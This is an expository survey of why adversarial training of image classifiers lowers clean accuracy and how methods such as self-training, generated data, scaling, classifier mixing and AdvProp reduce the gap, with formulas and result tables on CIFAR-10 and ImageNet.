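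The experiments suggest why adversarial training costs accuracy. Standard networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, and adversarial training discourages their use. Ilyas and colleagues calculated the effect for two classes that form Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ*, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. A standard classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. It therefore relies heavily on directions with little noise, even if the classes differ there by only a small amount that an attacker could reverse. With a small ℓ2 budget, robust training learns the same means but replaces Σ* with

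$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose 1/λ is 0.1. Robust training then treats a variance of 0.01 as 0.137, and a variance of 1 as 1.19. For the same difference in means, the standard classifier gives the quieter direction 100 times as much weight as the noisier one, and the robust classifier gives it about 9 times as much. The robust classifier is harder to fool, but it no longer uses the weights that are best for unaltered data.

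However, the relabelling experiment doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. It shows that non-robust features are enough for 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't measure how accurate a classifier could be with robust features alone. The non-robust features might be redundant. Ilyas and colleagues describe data that have non-robust features but can still be classified with perfect accuracy and robustness. Standard training on those data produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds the perfect one. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit no non-robust features, so these features are not the only source of vulnerability.

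### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier should exist for common image datasets. If a cat picture and a dog picture were within 2ε of each other, an attacker able to change each by up to ε could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could be right about both. They therefore searched four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), for the closest pictures with different labels, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with colour values from 0 to 1.

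| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy pictures in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Every distance is larger than 2ε. The ε for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the usual 4/255, but the distance of 0.180 is also more than twice 4/255.

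Yang and colleagues then prove that separation of this kind is sufficient for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can measure the distance from its input to the nearest possible picture of each class and return the closest class. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still returns "cat". Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

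That conclusion is stronger than their measurements support. They measured particular datasets and concede that close pairs may exist among pictures outside them, though they consider such pairs too rare to affect test accuracy much.

A more serious problem is that the invented data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Yang and colleagues point out that those data are not separated in principle, because normal distributions overlap. But in a sample of 50,000 examples with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the two closest examples with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, and a budget of 0.06 requires only 0.12. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and with 10,000 features two examples almost always differ a lot in at least one. The measured distance can therefore be large even when no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

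Building the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every possible picture of each class, but a training procedure has only examples. The proof would work even for pictures with random labels, as long as no two pictures with different labels were close together, even though nobody could learn to predict random labels on new pictures. Yang and colleagues built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness for some of the datasets as a proof of concept. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but how to train one from a limited number of pictures remains an open question.

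The four datasets did not include CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet, where robust models lose more accuracy than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, the measurements do rule out the simplest reason the loss might be unavoidable, which is that the attacker can turn many of its pictures into pictures from another class.

### Too little training data

A loss can also appear when the ideal classifier is both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares a standard network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Both classified 100% of the unaltered training pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained network also got 100% of them right under attack. On unaltered test pictures, the standard network's accuracy was 95.2% and the adversarially trained network's was 87.3%, falling to 45.8% under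 attack. The adversarially trained network was evidently large enough to fit the training set robustly, so the loss arises when it has to generalise to new pictures.

To show how this can happen, they invented a problem in which the inputs are numbers. Nearly all are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The correct output is the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so a graph of the correct outputs looks like a staircase. Moving an input by ε from a whole number never changes the correct output, so the ideal predictor is perfectly robust.

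Suppose there is no noise and the training set contains only the inputs 3 and 7. Standard training fits the smoothest curve through the two points, which is a straight line. The line is right at every whole number and slightly wrong only at the rare inputs in between. Robust training also requires, correctly, that the curve stay at 3 for inputs within ε of 3 and at 7 for inputs within ε of 7. The smoothest curve that does so is level around 3, then climbs to 7 and stays near it. For the input 9 it predicts roughly 7, while the straight line predicts 9, so the added requirements make the predictions worse even though they are true.

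The problem disappears once the training set covers all the steps. In simulations with 40 examples, robust training produced a staircase that generalised poorly. With 25,000, it came close to the ideal predictor and had lower error than standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues chose a convex problem, where training cannot get stuck at a bad solution, so the loss of accuracy with few examples must come from the data and the preference for smooth curves. When they made all the steps the same height, so that the robust solution was also the simplest, robust training helped at every sample size.

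Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give an even smaller example, in which adding one correct data point makes predictions worse. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the learner fits a weight to each of three inputs. When several sets of weights fit the data, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

- From the example (0, 0, 1) with y = 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1). It has missed x₁ but is right about the other two inputs.
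- Add the example (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1. The learner now has to explain this output using x₁ and x₂, and the smallest weights that do so are (½, ½, 1). It has wrongly given x₂ half the credit.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. The original weights have an expected squared error of 1. The added example raises it to (½)² × 1 + (½)² × 10 = 2.75. This happens because the learner treats errors in all weights as equally bad, while an error in the weight of x₂ adds ten times as much to the expected squared error as an equal error in the weight of x₁. The extra example would have helped if x₁ and x₂ had the same average square, or if there had been enough examples to determine all three weights.

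If this explanation is right, the accuracy gap should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that it does. They suggest that the gap would close with enough data, but this is an extrapolation, since the gap was still about 8 percentage points with all 50,000 training pictures. Fitting the training set also doesn't prove that the network could represent an ideal classifier for all pictures.

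Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Their adversarially trained networks did relatively well with few training pictures, and fell behind standard networks as the training set grew. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the accuracy gap from training against a weak attacker first widens with more data and then closes. With an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. It is still uncertain which of these cases applies to photographs at a budget of 8/255.

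*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and emphasises the amount of training data. If this is right, training on more pictures should recover some of the lost accuracy, even if the pictures are unlabelled. Raghunathan and colleagues found that training on extra unlabelled pictures improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

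### Whether robust error has the wrong definition

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, suspect that part of the loss comes from what adversarial training tries to minimise. Let p_d(y|x) be the true probability of label y for picture x, and p_θ(y|x) the probability that the model assigns. They write the usual robust error as

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

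Here B(x) is the set of pictures that the attacker can make from x, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula compares the model's output for the altered picture x′ with the true probabilities for the original picture x. A model therefore gets the lowest error by giving nearly the same output for every picture in B(x), even where the true probabilities change.

Suppose a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and an altered version within the budget shows a cat with probability 0.6. A model that returns exactly these probabilities is perfect by ordinary standards. But the formula for the usual robust error compares the model's 0.6 with the original 0.9, which gives an error of about 0.23. Even the true probabilities therefore don't minimise the robust error, which Pang and colleagues regard as a paradox.

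Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model with the true probabilities at the same altered picture:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Under SCORE, the perfect model has zero error. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a small network trained on it came close to the true probabilities, while one trained on the usual error produced a curve that was too flat.

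Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a proper distance, one for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They can then prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget and does not depend on the model. Lowering the usual error also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But once the usual error falls below C, pushing it further down forces SCORE up. In their example, C is about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise at about that point in training. In practice they replaced KL with squared error in existing methods, which improved the results under AutoAttack and, with a million generated training images, put their models among the best on RobustBench at the time.

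How much this explains depends on the size of C for photographs. If a perturbation within the budget never changes the true probabilities, C is zero and the two definitions are identical. Raghunathan and colleagues assume this, so Pang and colleagues' explanation can apply only where that assumption fails. It might fail for blurry or ambiguous pictures, but probably not for a clear photograph of a truck with a budget of 8/255.

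The new definition also does not remove the bound of Tsipras and colleagues. In their invented data, shifting the weak features changes which label is more likely, given the features. A classifier that follows the true probabilities has zero error under SCORE, although an attacker can make it return the wrong label almost every time. Accuracy and robustness are compatible under SCORE because those wrong answers no longer count as errors.

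### Accuracy that present training wastes

If current training methods cause the loss, changing them should raise clean accuracy without lowering robustness. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too much on any of them. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 91.68% to 93.05%, and its robust accuracy under PGD from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. With TRADES at its strongest penalty, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.46% to 84.69% and robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%.

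These gains show that the original training procedures left room to improve clean or robust accuracy without reducing the other. But the gains were small. Standard networks with dropout reached 96.66% on SVHN and 93.87% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap remained. Yang and colleagues suggest that closing it may require new architectures and optimization methods, since researchers designed the existing ones for clean accuracy. Closing the gap may also be computationally hard. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but is much harder to find than one that is only accurate.

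In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked whether adversarial training needs to perturb every training picture by the full budget. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they identified the pictures that the network classified correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of that budget, 0.8/255. These pictures lie very close to the decision boundary. The researchers then reduced the perturbations on these pictures during training, either to 0.8/255 or to zero.

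The network's robustness hardly changed, and with suitably reduced perturbations its clean accuracy rose. Reducing the perturbations on all the other pictures instead made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues think that full perturbations near the boundary contain no pattern the network can learn, and only make the boundary needlessly complicated. They also analysed an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes, and argue that a related training method can close the gap between standard and robust generalisation on that problem if it has enough unlabelled examples.

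A more complicated boundary is only one possible reason for the lower clean accuracy, so the explanation is less certain than the measurement. But if weaker perturbations on some pictures raise clean accuracy and leave robustness unchanged, ordinary adversarial training was losing that accuracy with no gain in robustness. The comparison was with another adversarially trained network, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap to a standard network, 11 points in Hou and Liu's experiments, is avoidable in this way.

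## How far more data, larger models and combined classifiers reduce the loss

More training data shrinks the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models, as we would expect if robust models lose accuracy because their training sets are too small. But even hundreds of millions of extra images have not closed the gap on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Labelling extra photographs

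Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10 without anyone labelling them by hand. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the 50,000 labelled pictures.
2. Use that network to label the extra pictures.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 pictures with a robust method such as TRADES, treating the machine-made labels as correct.

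The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied CIFAR-10. Most of its pictures show none of the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures, leaving out any that closely resembled a test picture.

Machine-made labels can work because robustness mainly requires a network to assign the same label to a picture and its altered copies, which doesn't depend on knowing the correct label. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN by hiding the labels of 531,000 extra pictures. Robust training on the 73,000 core pictures gave 94.7% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255. Adding the extra pictures with machine-made labels raised these figures to 97.1% and 86.0%. Using the true labels instead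 raised each figure by only 0.4 points more.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared robust self-training with standard training on the same extra images. Every network was a WideResNet-28-10, and the attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training method | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
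| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures raised the standard and robust accuracy of both robust methods. Without them, TRADES was 11.2 points below standard training in standard accuracy. With them, it was 6.7 points below a standard network trained on the same extra pictures, which implies that the extra data removed about 40% of the loss. By the same comparison, the gap for ordinary adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. TRADES with the extra pictures was 5.5 points below the original standard network, but that comparison is less fair because the original network didn't have the extra pictures.

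The figures vary slightly between experiments. Carmon and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.9% for TRADES, and when they tuned a PGD attack against their own model, that model's robust accuracy fell from 63.1% to 62.5%. They also found that extra data had diminishing returns, with the first 100,000 images producing about half the gain of all 500,000, although difficulties with tuning make this trend uncertain.

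In theory, robust self-training can do better than this. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in a noiseless linear problem with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher error on unaltered inputs than the standard model. Its robust error is also no higher than its error on unaltered inputs.

Their example with three weights helps explain why. The true weights were (1, 0, 1). A model fitted to one training example learned (0, 0, 1), with an expected squared error of 1. Adding a second, correct example moved the weights to (½, ½, 1) and raised the error to 2.75. Robust self-training fits both examples while keeping predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the first model's. The average square of x₂ is ten times that of x₁, so changing the weight on x₂ alters those predictions more. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and the error falls to about 0.09.

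### Generated pictures

Suitable photographs are not always available. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, instead generated pictures with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in a series of small steps. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had learned only from the dataset's own training pictures. It generates a picture of a requested class, so every picture comes with a label.

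They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of generated pictures. Each training run took the same time because generated pictures replaced some of the originals in each batch. The table gives the highest clean accuracy reached during training and the AutoAttack accuracy of the version that did best on held-out pictures.

| Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
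|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Without generated pictures, robust accuracy peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then fell by 9 points, while accuracy on the training set kept rising. With a million generated pictures, robust accuracy no longer fell. We would expect this if the original training set were too small for robust training. But the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs, so ordinary adversarial training must also have been making poor use of them.

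The gains flatten after about 500,000 images, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network. A WideResNet-70-16 trained for longer with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 63.56% and 34.64% for the previous best model without outside data.

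All of these comparisons are with earlier robust models. For a rough comparison with standard training, their best WideResNet-28-10 has 92.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.58% on CIFAR-100, which is 2.9 and 5.8 points below the standard networks of the same architecture that Hou and Liu trained. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained networks, which used no generated pictures, lost 9.0 and 18.1 points. The remaining loss is probably larger than 2.9 and 5.8 points, because generated pictures might have improved the standard networks too.

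The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also remains when classifiers train on generated images. With a million of these images, reducing the weight of the TRADES penalty from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%, a gain of about 1.3 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost.

### Larger models and a predicted ceiling

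Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much further larger networks and more generated pictures could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million pictures, and fitted a formula of this form to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

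L is the TRADES loss on test pictures, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked pictures. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures, so the first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large. Using the same computation as the 267-million-weight model of Wang, Pang and colleagues, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the larger model, and 93.11% clean accuracy, which was slightly lower.

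The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million generated pictures, counting repeats. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It beat the best model from Wang, Pang and colleagues by 3.0 points in robust accuracy but only 0.4 points in clean accuracy.

According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated pictures. Clean accuracy could then be anywhere from 90% to 100%, so the formula doesn't determine how large the accuracy gap would be.

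Part of the ceiling seems to come from attacks that make pictures hard for people to classify too. Bartoldson and colleagues had three of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best model got wrong. Even if people classified every other attacked picture correctly, their average accuracy would be only 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of those 727, the model chose the same wrong class as most of the people.

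This weakens one argument that the loss is avoidable. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an allowed perturbation never changes the correct answer, but by these judgements it changed the answer for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If an altered image of a horse looks like a deer, a classifier that still answers "horse" may have to mislabel some real deer. A small part of the loss at 8/255 could therefore be unavoidable. The evidence is thin, because all three judges belonged to the research team and the images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

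### The cost in computation

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the cost of adversarial training in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of classifying a picture once. A standard training step costs about 3. A step of TRADES with a ten-step attack costs about 27:

- 21 to build the attack, two for each step and one for the unaltered picture
- 2 to compare the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures
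- 4 to work out how to change the weights

The same computation would therefore pay for about nine times as many standard training steps, or for a much larger standard network.

The difference between complete training runs can be far greater. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Counted the same way, the standard WideResNet-28-10 that Hou and Liu trained took about 3 × 10¹⁷. The robust model used over 3,000 times as much computation, and its clean accuracy is still 1.7 points lower. Using that much computation for standard training would gain little on CIFAR-10, because the best standard models already make almost no errors there.

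Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness with current methods would require about 10³⁰ operations, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures as well as scale.

The computation required also held back work on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first adversarial training with PGD on that dataset, which was split across 53 workers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than a billion web images. Its AdvXL framework saves computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks.

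Their largest model, with about a billion weights, reached about 84% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The main comparison is again with an earlier robust model, which held the previous record for robust accuracy, 11.4 points lower. The new model's clean accuracy is about 7 points below that of CoCa, the best standard model in VanillaBench. CoCa also learned from billions of images outside ImageNet, so unequal training data explains less of this gap than of most gaps in that benchmark.

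### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of training one better network, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined two existing ones. For each class, the mixture averages the probabilities from a standard and a robust classifier:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}$$

The weight α is at least ½, so the robust classifier has at least as much influence as the standard one. Suppose α is 0.6 and the picture shows a cat.

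- On the unaltered picture, the robust classifier is unsure and wrongly prefers "dog", with 0.45 against 0.40 for "cat". The standard classifier gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. The mixture gives "cat" 0.63 and "dog" 0.27, so it is right.
- On an attacked copy, the standard classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1. The robust classifier gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. The mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.43, so it is right again.

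The standard classifier can't change the robust one's answer if the robust one gives that answer a probability more than (1 − α)/α above any other, which is 0.67 here. The mixture therefore works well if the robust classifier is confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong. Robust classifiers tend to behave this way. MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by transforming the robust classifier's scores with a three-parameter formula, without further training of either network.

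On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than its robust classifier alone and 0.87 points less robust accuracy under attacks designed for the mixture. It gained about 9 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost, much more than the 1.3 points gained by adjusting the TRADES penalty, though that was measured on CIFAR-10.

The mixture still trades clean accuracy against robustness. If the robust classifier is confidently wrong about an unaltered picture, the standard classifier can't correct it. If an attack fools the standard classifier completely, the mixture is right only where the robust classifier is right by a wide enough margin. The result shows that many robust classifiers give up more clean accuracy than their robustness requires, but not that accuracy and robustness are fully compatible.

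### New training methods of 2026

Hou and Liu tried to get the benefits of several networks from one. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes the expected perturbation budget as a second input. A small added network, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each group of features. During training, the budget varies at random between 0 and 8/255.

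Their tables include standard models, so readers can see how much loss remains. On unaltered pictures, the table compares TCN set to a budget of 0 with a standard model. On pictures attacked with 20 steps of PGD, it compares TCN set to 8/255 with a model trained only at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Standard model, clean | TCN, clean | Model trained at 8/255, robust | TCN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
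| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.09% | 93.85% | 43.10% | 45.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37% | 94.56% | 45.09% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42% | 70.71% | 20.10% | 20.34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38% | 75.42% | 22.95% | 22.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40% | 54.99% | 36.76% | 34.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84% | 68.48% | 39.61% | 21.82% |

When set for no attack, TCN seems to come within about a point of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a different setting, it seems to be more robust than the specialised model. A user who knows there will be no attack could use a standard model and do slightly better, so TCN's main benefit is that users don't have to store a separate network for every budget. It works less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where the wider network's robust accuracy is almost 18 points lower than the specialised model's.

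The other new methods are compared mainly with earlier robust training, so an improvement does not necessarily bring them close to a standard model. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues use reduced perturbations near the decision boundary and also add a penalty. They make two varied copies of a picture, for example by cropping it differently, attack both, and blend the results. The penalty pushes the network's output for the blend towards the blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than four common robust training methods and 14 more recent ones.

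*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that the features inside a diffusion model are already partly robust, and that training a classifier to produce similar features improved adversarial training across several datasets.

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially train only about 5% of the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They choose the weights with the largest gradients during one trial pass through the training data. With a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches, this gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarially training all the weights. It also gave 3.04 points more clean accuracy than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The method needs less memory but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic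 operations.

Wang, Ding and Wang argue that robustness depends on a small group of weights, and that leaving the others unchanged preserves clean accuracy. To test the first claim, they took a fully adversarially trained vision transformer and set the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero. Robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network needs many of the same weights to classify ordinary images.

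## When adversarial examples raise accuracy

Adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy if researchers use them as extra training data and don't require the model to resist attacks. When Mądry and colleagues use adversarial training as a defence, they train only on attacked pictures, set the perturbation budget to the largest change the model should withstand, and judge the model by its accuracy under attack. A researcher who wants higher clean accuracy judges the model on unaltered pictures, usually trains on those pictures too, and uses whatever budget gives the best result.

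An attack used this way is a form of data augmentation, like flipping or cropping a picture to get another training example with the same label. Unlike flipping or cropping, it searches for the altered copy on which the network currently performs worst.

### When training data are scarce

If augmentation helps, it should help most when training images are few. Tsipras and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet. They varied the number of training images and the perturbation budget, and measured clean accuracy each time.

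On MNIST, adversarially trained networks were more accurate than standard ones when training images were scarce. The benefit was weaker on the two photographic datasets, and the robust networks fell behind as the training sets grew. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a small dataset may not contain enough information to learn a good standard classifier, so training the network to ignore small changes to an image helps. They think this may help less with photographs than with handwritten digits.

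The benefit nearly disappears when models train on the full MNIST training set. Standard training gave 99.31% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 99.36% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 99.41% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These gains amount to 5 and 10 more correct images out of 10,000, too few to be strong evidence of a benefit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%.

Adding unaltered pictures to the training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but does not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues trained on batches that were half unaltered and half attacked, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.72%, compared with 79.57% for training on attacked pictures alone and 92.20% for standard training. Robust accuracy was 37.56%, down from 41.93% for training on attacked pictures alone.

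### How AdvProp works

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used a mixture of this kind to beat standard training on the whole of ImageNet. The experiments mainly used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from B0, with 5.3 million weights, to the much larger B7.

Training only on adversarial images, perturbed by up to 4/255, lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does. EfficientNet-B3 scored 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after standard training. But when Xie and colleagues switched to unaltered images for the last part of training, B3 came within 0.2 points of the standard network, and B7 beat its standard version by 0.3 points. The networks had apparently learned something useful from the adversarial images, so the team looked for a way to train on both kinds at once.

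Their method, AdvProp, minimises the sum of the loss on each picture and the loss on its attacked copy:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Earlier researchers had found that this joint loss lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each feature inside the network:

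$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of pictures. The network keeps running averages of them to use at test time. The scale γ and the shift β are learned weights.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of picture, but a mean of 0 on unaltered pictures and 2 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is wrong for both kinds. An unaltered picture with a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean for its kind, but normalisation turns that value into 0, as if it were average.

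AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, a main set for unaltered pictures and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. All other weights are shared. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unaltered pictures and attack the network with PGD, using the auxiliary layers.
2. Pass the unaltered pictures through the network with the main layers and compute their loss.
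3. Pass the attacked pictures through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss.
4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers, which add only 0.5% to B7's weight count, after training. The finished classifier has the same size and speed as a standard one, and it treats every picture as unaltered.

### What AdvProp gains

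The table compares three ways of training EfficientNet-B7. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error, which is the model's error relative to an older network's, averaged over the kinds of damage. Lower is better. The other columns give accuracy.

| Training method | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
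| Joint loss, one set of normalisation layers | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

AdvProp classifies about 350 more of the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images correctly than standard training does, and its gains on the three harder datasets are much larger. The joint loss alone accounts for most of B7's gain on ImageNet, so the separate layers matter mainly for the harder datasets.

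Separate batch normalization layers matter more in other networks. With a single set of layers, the joint loss lowered the accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses separate layers, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Xie and colleagues think earlier attempts with the joint loss failed because the networks were weaker and the perturbation budget was 16/255, four times theirs. Since even ResNet-200 lost accuracy at 4/255, they suggest that architecture matters too.

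The best budget depends on the size of the network:

| Training method | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| AdvProp, budget 1/255 | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AdvProp, budget 4/255 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

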